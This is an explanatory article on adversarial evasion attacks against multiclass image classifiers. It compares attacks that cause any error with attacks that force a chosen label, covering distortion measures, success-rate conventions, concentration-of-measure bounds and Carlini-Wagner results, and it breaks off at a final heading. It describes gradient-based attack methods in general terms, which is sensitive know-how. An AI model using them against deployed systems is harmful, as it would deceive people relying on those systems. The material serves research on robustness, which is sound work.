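# Targeted attacks in multiclass classification: why steering a prediction to one chosen class is harder than causing any error

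## What targeted and untargeted attacks ask for

A multiclass classifier assigns each input exactly one of three or more labels, such as which digit a scan shows or which employee is in front of a camera. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to work on spam filters in 2004. It grew into a large field a decade later, when researchers found that image-recognition networks mislabel pictures with changes that a person can hardly see.

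An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. The difference can matter in face recognition. Someone on a watch list who walks past a camera only needs the system to misidentify them, but someone trying to get through an office door with a face lock needs the system to mistake them for a person with access. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) use much the same pair of cases to distinguish the two aims in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes printed eyeglass frames that can serve either purpose.

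### From an input to a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, as input. For a 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale picture, the list holds 784 brightness values; for a row in a table, it holds the values in the columns. The model computes one score per class from x and reports the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the last layer usually produces raw scores, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which class wins. Other models compute their scores differently. The vision system of the iCub, the humanoid robot that Melis and colleagues attacked, uses one linear classifier per class to separate that class from all the rest, and it also picks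 the class with the highest score.

The classifier gives each input x a label f(x). The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs given that label. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, picture the classifier as a boundary that divides the input space into these regions, and an evasion attack as a move from one region into another. Apart from ties, every input, even a meaningless one, belongs to exactly one region, because one class always has the highest score. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, recount an experiment in which a network confidently labelled a noise-filled image as a television.

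### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Let y be the true label of x, and x' the altered input. The untargeted attacker wants

f(x') ≠ y,

and the targeted attacker wants

f(x') = t, for a chosen t other than y.

Here y is the source class and t the target class.

In terms of scores, Melis and colleagues handle both aims with one quantity, the margin of a class: its own score minus the highest score among all the other classes. The margin is positive exactly when the model reports that class. An untargeted attack pushes the margin of the true class below zero. A targeted attack pushes the margin of the target class above zero. Suppose a model gives an input of class A the scores 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. Shifting slightly more than 0.15 from A to B is enough to change the label to B, and the untargeted attacker is done. An attacker who wants C has to lift it above both A and B,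 which takes a shift of slightly more than 0.25 from A to C. (Scores are not distances. How far the input itself must move to produce such a shift depends on the model.)

Melis and colleagues also illustrate the difference with three classes of points on a plane. Starting from the same blue point, the untargeted attack moves into the red region because red is closest, while the targeted attack moves toward green, its chosen class. Any successful targeted attack would also count as a successful untargeted one, but not the reverse. So for any one input, the smallest change that causes an error is the smallest of the minimum changes needed to reach each wrong class.

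With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. If the only labels are "spam" and "legitimate", any error on a spam message labels it "legitimate". In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) extend a two-class account of attacks to several classes. They note that misclassification has no single meaning once there is more than one wrong class, and that specific errors are a plausible aim only in multiclass problems. The large literature on two-class spam and malware detectors therefore cannot show that a chosen error is harder to cause than an arbitrary one, because each message or file has only one wrong label.

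Papers have used different terms for these attacks. Muñoz-González and colleagues, Melis and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli write "error-generic" for untargeted and "error-specific" for targeted, because earlier security research already used "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or sample, as opposed to an "indiscriminate" attack on anyone. In that older sense, an attack that makes one employee unrecognisable is targeted even if the attacker would accept any wrong name. Papernot and colleagues used "targeted misclassification" to mean producing any input that the model assigns to the target class, such as a set of speckles that it classifies as a digit. Their "source/target misclassification", which starts from an existing image of another class, is what most later work calls a targeted attack. NIST uses "targeted" and "untargeted" in the sense given here.

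The word "wrong" can also have different meanings. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, list three. The new label may differ from the model's original label, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the altered input. The three meanings are nearly equivalent when the model is accurate and the change is small.

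### How large a change

Without a limit on the change, both aims are trivial, since the attacker could replace the input with a genuine member of another class. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which the distance between x and x' may not exceed. Distortion is the size of the change the attacker actually makes. Researchers often restrict the input values as well, for example by requiring each pixel to stay between 0 and 255. Melis and colleagues point out that the same kind of constraint can confine the attack to part of the image, such as the area of a sticker.

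Carlini and Wagner define three common measures of distortion: the number of features changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2), and the largest change to any single feature (L∞). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report mean squared error, which is the squared Euclidean length divided by the number of features. Papernot and colleagues report the share of features changed.

Take an input with four features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and two different ways of changing it:

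| Change to the four features | Features changed | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +0.3, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0625 |
| +0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

In the first row, the Euclidean length is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25 divided by 4, or 0.0625. The two changes are equally large by both measures. But only the second stays within a limit of 0.3 on the largest single change, and only the first stays within a limit of two altered features. A claim about how much more distortion targeted attacks need therefore depends on the measure used.

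Mean squared error also depends on the size of the input. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5 has a mean squared error of about 0.00002 on a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 features, and about 0.0000005 on one of 400 by 400 pixels. The scale of the features matters too, since a change of 51 brightness levels out of 255 is a change of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Researchers usually compare targeted and untargeted attacks in one of two ways. One is to fix the budget and count how often each attack succeeds. The other is to find the smallest change to each input that is enough for the attack to succeed, then take the average or median. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines this second measure for both kinds of attack. With a large budget, both may succeed every time, so their success rates would be equal even if the targeted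 attack needed twice the distortion. Biggio and Roli recommend a curve over a range of budgets, which avoids this problem.

None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In some fields, the change doesn't need to be small. Altered malware must still work as malware, however much of the file changes. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic, allows only added padding and delay, and counts a disguised flow as a failure if it breaks the rules of the network.

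### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs to which the model assigns a label the attacker counts as success. It depends a good deal on which inputs go into the denominator.

Inputs that the model already gets wrong can inflate an untargeted attack's success rate. If a model is 90% accurate and success is measured over the whole test set, an attack that changes nothing scores 10%. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, vision and text, avoids this by counting only inputs that the model originally labelled correctly, as do Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified.

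The success rate of a targeted attack should leave out inputs that truly belong to the target class and inputs that the model already labels with it, because neither group needs an attack to end up there. Suppose that three classes are equally common, that the classifier makes no mistakes, and that an attack moves 40% of the inputs from the other two classes into the target while the target's own members stay put. The correct success rate is 40%. Counting the target's own members as successes and dividing by all inputs gives 60%. The same mistake gives 46% with ten classes and barely changes the figure with a thousand. It always inflates the targeted success rate, which makes the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks look narrower than it is.

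Published formulas differ in which inputs they count in the denominator. *NetGuise* and *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) both divide targeted successes by the whole test set, so readers have to check the set-up to see whether that set included members of the target class. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) subtracts the members of the target class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues remove both groups. Their targeted and untargeted denominators still differ, though only slightly for accurate models, because a cat that the model already mistakes for a fox is excluded from the untargeted count but remains a fair candidate for an attack aimed at "dog".

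### Which average

A targeted success rate can describe one source-target pair, one target averaged over all the sources, or all the pairs together. With m classes there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes 6 for three classes, 90 for ten and 999,000 for a thousand. Some invented figures show how much an average can hide:

| Source class | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 30% |
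| B | 80% | – | 50% |
| C | 40% | 70% | – |
| Average for the target | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The average success rate over all six pairs is 60%, but this doesn't show how much easier B is to reach than C, or that the attack fails more often than it succeeds from A to C and from C to A. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who define the same three levels for the risk of attack, give every pair equal weight so that common classes do not dominate. If 80% of the eligible inputs for target C came from class A and 20% from class B, the success rate for C would be 34% averaged over inputs, instead of 40% with equal weights.

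Carlini and Wagner average differently, according to how the target is chosen for each input. Their average case uses a random wrong label, their best case uses the wrong label that is easiest to reach, and their worst case uses the hardest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, they try 100 random targets per image to save time. Their worst case can be a different class for each image, whereas the worst case in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is the single most difficult target class, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

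### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and parameters. The parameters matter most, and Papernot and colleagues needed only the architecture and the weights. With these, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how the margin responds to a small change in each feature. Melis and colleagues take a step in the direction that changes the margin fastest, bring the result back within the budget if necessary, and repeat until the margin stops changing. Untargeted and targeted runs differ only in the choice of class and the direction of the step.

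In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may include scores or only the final label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trying many slightly different inputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and hope that the altered input transfers, meaning that it also fools the original model.

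Biggio and Roli object that the term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its features are pixels, and usually knows roughly what kind of images it was trained on. A targeted attacker must also know at least that the target class is one of the model's labels.

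## Why one chosen class is farther away than the nearest one

For an input x that the model correctly labels y, let d(x) be the size of the smallest untargeted change and d_t(x) the size of the smallest change that reaches class t. The two aims are then related by

d(x) = the minimum of d_t(x) over all classes t other than y.

A targeted attack therefore needs at least as much distortion as the untargeted attack, and the same amount only when the target is the nearest class. This holds for every classifier and every measure of distortion, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the regions.

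At a fixed budget, an untargeted attack succeeds on every input that has at least one wrong class within reach. If the attacker always finds the smallest change, the untargeted success rate is at least the rate for the easiest target and at most the sum of the rates for all the targets. For example, if each of nine wrong classes is within reach of 10% of the inputs, the untargeted rate is 10% when the same inputs are within reach of all nine, and 90% when each vulnerable input is within reach of only one.

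Published figures can still show a higher success rate for one target than for the untargeted attack, for two reasons. First, the two rates may be calculated over different inputs. If classes A, B and C are equally common, and an attacker can move every member of A and B into C but cannot move any member of C, the success rate for target C is 100% because it excludes C's own members, while the untargeted rate is 67% because it includes them. Second, real attacks search for a small change and sometimes miss it, so an untargeted attack may miss a change that a targeted attack finds. An attacker can compensate for a poor untargeted search by targeting every wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest change that works.

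### The distance to a boundary

In a linear classifier, the score of class k is f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_k is a constant. The boundary between the source class y and another class k is the set of points where their scores are equal. Its Euclidean distance from x is

(f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_y‖,

the gap between the scores divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors. The numerator is how far class k is behind, and the denominator is how fast it catches up when the input moves in the best direction. The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. A class that is 1 point behind and gains 1 point per unit of change is at distance 1, but a class that is 2 points behind and gains 4 is at distance 0.5.

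*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula in an untargeted attack. The attack computes the distance to every boundary and moves the input to the nearest one. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the attack treats the scores as linear around the current point, takes a step, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. The resulting changes aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but they averaged only 2% to 3% of the image's length on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

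For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest class, because the input leaves the source region at the first boundary it crosses, where the nearest class ties with the source and all others still score lower. A targeted attack has to raise the chosen class's score above all the others, but the formula compares that class only with the source, so for any class other than the nearest it gives a lower limit on the distance. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, accordingly lists DeepFool as unusable for a chosen target.

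### A class in between

A classifier with one feature, x, is enough to show what can go wrong. Let its three class scores be A = 0, B = x − 1 and C = 2x − 3.

| x | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | A and B tie |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C tie |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | C |

Starting from x = 0, the attacker reaches B at distance 1. The formula gives a distance of 1.5 for C. C's score equals A's there, but B's score is higher than both. C has the highest score only beyond x = 2, so the attacker must move the input twice as far to reach C as to cause any error. In the Iris data, a well-known table of flower measurements, one species lies between the other two in much the same way.

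B is nearer but easy to overshoot. From x = 0, any step to the right longer than 1 causes an error, but only a step between 1 and 2 produces the label B. A step of 2.5 therefore succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as an attack targeting B. An attack that always uses its whole budget can miss a target it would have hit with a smaller budget. An optimal attack avoids this problem because it can use less than the budget allows.

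Some classes can't be reached at all. If a class D with score 0.5x − 1 replaces C, the formula puts D at distance 2. But D beats A only when x is above 2 and beats B only when x is below 0, so D never has the highest score.

With more features, the attacker may be able to go around the class in between. Suppose a second feature z, which starts at 0, lowers the score of B, so that B = x − 1 − z. The attacker can now reach the edge of C at x = 1.5 and z = 0.5, a distance of 1.58 instead of 2. But the distance to B also falls, from 1 to 0.71. C was twice as far away as B and is now 2.2 times as far, so an extra feature can bring both classes closer and still widen the relative gap between them.

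How often a third class gets in the way depends on the angles between the weight vectors. If these are perpendicular and equally long, moving straight toward the target's boundary raises the target's score, lowers the source's by the same amount, and leaves the rest unchanged. The source and target scores meet halfway, so a third class is in the way if its score is above that midpoint. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) lists the scores a small digit classifier gave an image of a 7: 11.98 for 7, 5.33 for 2, 2.37 for 3, 1.72 for 5 and −10.54 for 8. The network isn't linear, but its scores can illustrate the rule. With 3 as the target, the midpoint is about 7.2 and no third class is above it. With 8 as the target, the midpoint is 0.72, and 2, 3 and 5 are all above it. A target with a very low starting score needs a larger increase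 and also has more classes to overtake.

Real weight vectors are not always perpendicular. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that must represent more classes than they have dimensions, so the classes' vectors overlap. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To measure how well the overlaps predict these side effects, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the source and target was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In a tightly compressed network, then, raising one class's score also raises the scores of others, and one of them may end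 up above the target.

### Why more features might narrow the gap

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a theorem relevant to how the extra distance to a chosen class changes with the number of features, n. The theorem applies to inputs whose features all lie between 0 and 1, so the input space is an n-dimensional cube with volume 1. The proof relies on concentration of measure, which means that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space.

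For example, if an image's n pixel values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, its average brightness varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29/√n. Increasing every pixel value by that amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.29, whatever n is. An image three standard deviations darker than average is therefore less than 0.9 from the half of all possible images whose average brightness is above 0.5. By comparison, two random colour images of 64 by 64 pixels are typically about 45 apart.

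If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points more than ε away from it occupy at most e^(−πε²) of the cube's volume, which is about 4% for ε = 1 and less than four millionths for ε = 2. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of result for untargeted attacks. If a class fills less than half of the cube, everything outside it fills more than half, so almost every point is close to a point with a wrong label. Applying this to members of class i rather than to all points in the cube requires a limit U_i on how densely the class is packed compared with a uniform spread. Then at most a share U_i e^(−πε²) of the class is safe from attacks of size ε.

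A single target region may fill only a tenth of the cube, too little for this argument to work directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore widen the target region first, by a distance ε₀, until it fills at least half. Suppose that the widened region still filled less than half. The rest of the cube would then fill more than half, and the points more than ε₀ away from it would have a volume of at most e^(−πε₀²). The original target region consists entirely of such points. So if every region has a volume of at least V₀, making e^(−πε₀²) smaller than V₀ rules this case out. The extra radius only has to exceed

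ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀) / π).

The widened region now fills at least half of the cube, and the earlier argument applies to it. All but a share U_i e^(−πε²) of class i lies within ε + ε₀ of the target, compared with ε for an untargeted attack. The authors state the result in mean squared error, γ = ε²/n. The targeted guarantee is then γ multiplied by

(1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))².

The extra radius doesn't depend on n. If γ stays fixed, the radius ε grows with √n, so ε₀ matters less as n grows and the factor approaches 1. The table uses γ = 0.0001 and regions of equal size, so V₀ is 1 divided by the number of classes. The two values of n correspond to colour images of 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels.

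| Classes | Extra radius ε₀ | Factor at n = 12,288 | Factor at n = 480,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 3.14 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 4.38 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.48 | 5.46 | 1.47 |

When the class regions are equal in size, the extra radius grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of classes. Going from ten classes to a thousand adds about 0.6 to it.

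Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' final bound has an extra 2 in front of the square root, which raises the two factors for ten classes to about 6.5 and 1.56. Their derivation doesn't need it, and the limit is 1 either way. Shafahi and colleagues had already proved an inequality for sets of any volume that gives a tighter result. With V₀ = 1/10, it reduces the extra radius from 0.86 to 0.51 and the factors to about 2.1 and 1.15.

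### Guarantees and actual distances

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the relative overhead of a targeted attack vanishes as n grows. Their proof shows something weaker, because it compares two upper limits on the change an attacker needs, and the smallest changes that work can be far below both.

A classifier that sorts random images by average brightness is a counterexample. It labels the darkest third of the cube "dark", the next third "medium" and the rest "bright", and we assume these labels are correct. The classes lie in order along one direction, as in the three-class line example, and the theorem's conditions all hold. A typical dark image is about 0.15 from the medium region and 0.40 from the bright one, and these distances barely change with the number of pixels. At any resolution, changing the label to "bright" therefore requires a perturbation about 2.6 times as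 long as the shortest one that causes an error, with nearly 7 times the mean squared error.

Holding γ fixed also strengthens the guarantee as n grows. For a class spread evenly over the cube, a γ of 0.0001 covers about 98% of inputs at n = 12,288, with an untargeted radius of 1.1. At n = 480,000, the radius is 6.9 and the guarantee covers nearly all inputs. If the attacker instead wants the same 98% coverage at every resolution, the radius stays at 1.1 and the factor for ten classes stays at 3.1. The extra mean squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but so does the untargeted error.

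### Real images fill very little of the cube

The theorem also assumes that no class is packed too densely, but the authors' measurements show that real image classes are packed too densely. For each class in three image collections, they found the smallest box that contained all the images and was aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. They wrote its volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller box. At 64 by 64 pixels, λ averaged 1.82 for photographs of vegetable seeds, 1.53 for photographs of food, and 2.02 for AI-generated pictures sorted by generator.

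A class confined to a volume of e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. Putting this into the theorem gives a guaranteed success probability of at best

1 − e^(n(λ − πγ)),

which is above zero only if γ is greater than λ/π. For the seed photographs that means a mean squared error above 0.58. Two images of random pixels differ by only about 0.17, and the attacks in the paper typically needed between 0.000001 and 0.0001. Even the least tightly packed class in the three collections, at the lowest resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, would need a γ above 0.21. More pixels make matters worse: the average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

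These estimates are rough, because the method needed at least 30,000 images per class and most of them were flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to be informative at the distortions that attacks actually use. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the results of the same paper's experiments, in which targeted attacks succeeded at about 2 to 4 times the untargeted mean squared error on average, and the ratio usually fell as resolution rose.

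Its other assumption, that every decision region fills at least some fixed share of the cube, is common in this kind of theory but also doubtful. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the earlier concentration results as covering partitions into a small number of sets of non-negligible size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible share. Their box measurements are evidence against this, because a region could contain every image in a class and still have almost no volume.

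Suppose the target's region has a volume of e^(−0.01n). The extra radius then grows with √n, as the untargeted radius does, and by itself corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.003 at every resolution, 32 times the γ used in the table. A classifier that is allowed to answer "don't know" could have regions this small. An attacker could still degrade such a classifier by pushing images into the "don't know" region, as Shafahi and colleagues note, but this would not help an attacker who needs a particular label.

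Shafahi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that resolution matters in itself. They consider enlarging MNIST's 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that the smallest change guaranteed to fool every possible classifier becomes exactly b times longer, so its mean squared error stays the same. The class density grows fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance needn't change either, since it stays the same for a classifier that averages each block and then applies the original model.

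### Reaching any class by changing a few features

Shamir, Safran and colleagues measured targeted attacks by how many features the attacker must change, with no limit on the size of each change. They argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m features is usually enough to move any input into any chosen class.

The argument applies to networks whose scores are piecewise linear in the input, including the common kind that replaces negative internal values with zero. The attacker starts with an input x and any image from the target class. Along the straight line from x to that image, the m class scores follow a path. The attacker then tries to reproduce this path by changing only m features of x and holding the rest fixed. Within each linear piece, those m features control the m scores, so the attacker can usually find the small change that follows the path. At the end, x has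 exactly the scores of the target image, and only m features have changed, though each may have changed many times and by any amount. This solves the problem of the class in between, because the attacker matches the scores of every class at once.

The path can get stuck where two linear pieces meet, so the authors allow one extra feature. They tested the method on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. They turned a 7 into each of the nine other digits by changing the same 11 of its 784 pixels in different ways. They found no solution with 10 pixels, and many runs with 11 also failed. They repeated the search from random variations, up to 1,000 times, and kept the best result.

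Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't carry over to Euclidean length, because many small changes to the same pixel still count as one changed feature but can add up to a long distance. They also acknowledge that the new pixel values may fall outside the valid range, and that they couldn't prove the search never stalls partway. The result is also little help in measuring the gap between causing any error and reaching a chosen class, because it concerns copying all m scores, while a targeted attack only has to give the target class the highest score. Shamir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough to cause some error on most CIFAR-10 test images.

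Shamir and colleagues thought that concentration arguments could explain only untargeted attacks, because a point near the edge of its region probably has just one other region next to it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' theorem answers this objection for regions that are not too small. Shamir and colleagues also objected that natural images may sit deep inside their class's region, away from the boundary that most of the region's points are close to. This objection still stands, and measurements of how little space image classes occupy easily allow for this possibility.

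Shamir later took up Euclidean distance in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). He and his co-authors start from the idea that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They argue that during training, the decision boundary moves close to that surface and then bends slightly around the training images, so a short step off the surface changes the label. The paper deals with two classes, but they remark that with more classes, the boundaries between different pairs point in roughly perpendicular directions. If so, each target has its own short way off the surface, and an attacker heading for one class would seldom run into another. The overlaps that Stevinson and colleagues found suggest this would be less true of tightly compressed networks.

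### How far each class extends

A more recent theory, presented in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), considers how widely a class's region extends. The region is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with at least 90% probability. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli sample it by starting from random noise and changing it until the network is that confident, then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with only about 10 for natural images of one class.

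They connect dimension to distance with a simple model, in which a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the class is roughly

(D − d)/6,

plus a term for the ellipsoid's limited extent. With D = 3,072, the first part is about 509 for a class with 20 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060. On this account, an ordinary network puts every class close to every input, so any target is cheap.

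In tests on 18 networks, the harder a network was to fool, the fewer dimensions its classes had and the farther they were from random noise. Part of this pattern comes from the sampling method. If a small change turns noise into a confident "cat", the samples still look like noise, so they spread over nearly every dimension. The link between dimension and distance is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

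According to the theory, classes with fewer dimensions should be farther away, which might make some targets harder to reach than others in the same network. In one of the most robust networks tested, "deer" had 80 dimensions, "dog" 133 and "horse" 140, while the average for the most robust networks was about 250. But the robustness scores in the comparison come from untargeted attacks, so they don't measure whether "deer" would be a harder label to obtain when an attacker starts from a real photograph.

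## How much extra change a chosen target costs when the model is known

To measure how much extra distortion a chosen label requires, researchers run targeted and untargeted attacks on the same model and compare the distortion. An attacker who knows the model's parameters needs a loss, which measures how far the model is from a given answer, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a class. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true class, −log p_y, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on the target class, −log p_t.

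### Two losses

The two losses push the logits in different directions. The table lists these directions for the earlier input of class A, with its scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 read as probabilities.

| Class | Probability | Push for any error | Push toward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.90 |

The untargeted attack lowers A and raises the other classes in proportion to the probability each already has, so most of the increase goes to B, the runner-up. The attack toward C has to raise C a long way while holding down both A and B.

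Targeted and untargeted attacks also have different probability thresholds for success. With ten classes, an error is certain once the probability of the true class drops below 10%, and possible anywhere below 50%. The target class is certain to be predicted only above 50% and cannot be predicted below 10%. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the greater ease of untargeted attacks to this difference between lowering one confidence and raising another. That is only part of the reason, because the probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one always raises others, and the untargeted attacker doesn't care which.

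When the model is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to nearly zero for an untargeted attack but stays large for a targeted one. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, note that the loss can then grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. They therefore divide the gradient by its length before each step.

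### Following the gradient

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, moving every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. An iterative attack, like that of Melis and colleagues, can change direction when the scores stop responding to pixel changes as they did at the start.

Searching for the smallest successful change is harder than searching within a fixed budget, because an attacker can shorten a change that exceeds the budget but has no equally simple way to make a failed change succeed. Rony and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the budget as it goes, rescaling the total change to a set length after each gradient step. If the input was already fooling the model, the algorithm makes the next length slightly smaller; otherwise, it makes it slightly larger. The change therefore settles close to the boundary, often within 100 steps.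 A targeted run differs from an untargeted one only in the class and the direction of the step, as in Melis and colleagues' attack and the algorithm in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021).

### Carlini and Wagner's margin objective

Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the gap between logits. Their targeted attack looks for the change δ that minimises

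‖δ‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i − Z_t, −κ),

where Z_i is the logit of class i at the altered input. The inner difference is the target's margin with the sign reversed. With κ set to 0, the second term disappears once the target is ahead, and the search can concentrate on making the change smaller. A larger κ asks for a more confident mistake. In the untargeted version, as Rony and colleagues give it, the inner difference is the margin of the true class. On the image of a 7 whose logits appear in the previous section, the gap to close is 6.65 for any error, 9.61 for the target 3 and 22.52 for the target 8.

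The constant c balances reaching the target class against keeping the change small. The attack never reaches the target if c is too small, and when c is too large, the first steps move toward the target regardless of how much they change the image. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works for each image. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST ranged from about 1/2,000 to 32, which is one reason the attack is slow.

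Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST attacks, and the choice mattered most for difficult targets. One loss used the margin between the target class and the highest-scoring other class. When the margin was computed from probabilities, the attack reached the easiest target 80% of the time, a random one 44% and the hardest 18%. When it was computed from logits, the attack always succeeded. Softmax flattens differences when the model is confident, so a target with a very low probability gives the attacker almost no gradient to follow. Someone who tried only the probability version would have concluded that most digits can't be turned into their hardest targets.

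Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded in this test, but their changes were 25% to 29% larger than those found with the logit margin. The increase was about the same for easy, random and hard targets, so the ratios between their distances barely changed. An inefficient loss can therefore overstate the distance to every target with little effect on how the targets compare.

### The easiest, a random and the hardest target

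With the logit margin, Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments reached every target on three kinds of image. The average Euclidean lengths were as follows.

| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

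The CIFAR-10 ratios are too high because the network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already gets wrong counts as an easiest-target attack of length zero. Leaving out the zeros raises the easiest case to about 0.21 and lowers the two ratios to roughly 1.6 and 2.4. For ImageNet, the extremes are the easiest and hardest of 100 random targets in the paper's text, but are labeled "untargeted" and "least likely" in its table. If the text is right, the true gap is wider, because 100 random classes will usually miss both the nearest and the farthest class.

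The gap between the easiest and hardest targets depends heavily on how distortion is measured. On ImageNet, the hardest target required changing 108 times as many pixels as the easiest (5,200 versus 48), but the largest change to any single value was only 2.5 times as big.

In these results, the gap widens as the images get larger, from 784 features on MNIST to 268,203 on ImageNet, but what the images show, the networks and the number of classes also change. The number of classes matters by itself, because the nearest of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes is likely to be much closer than a typical one. Isolating the effect of image size would require testing the same pictures at several sizes.

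### The same pictures at four resolutions

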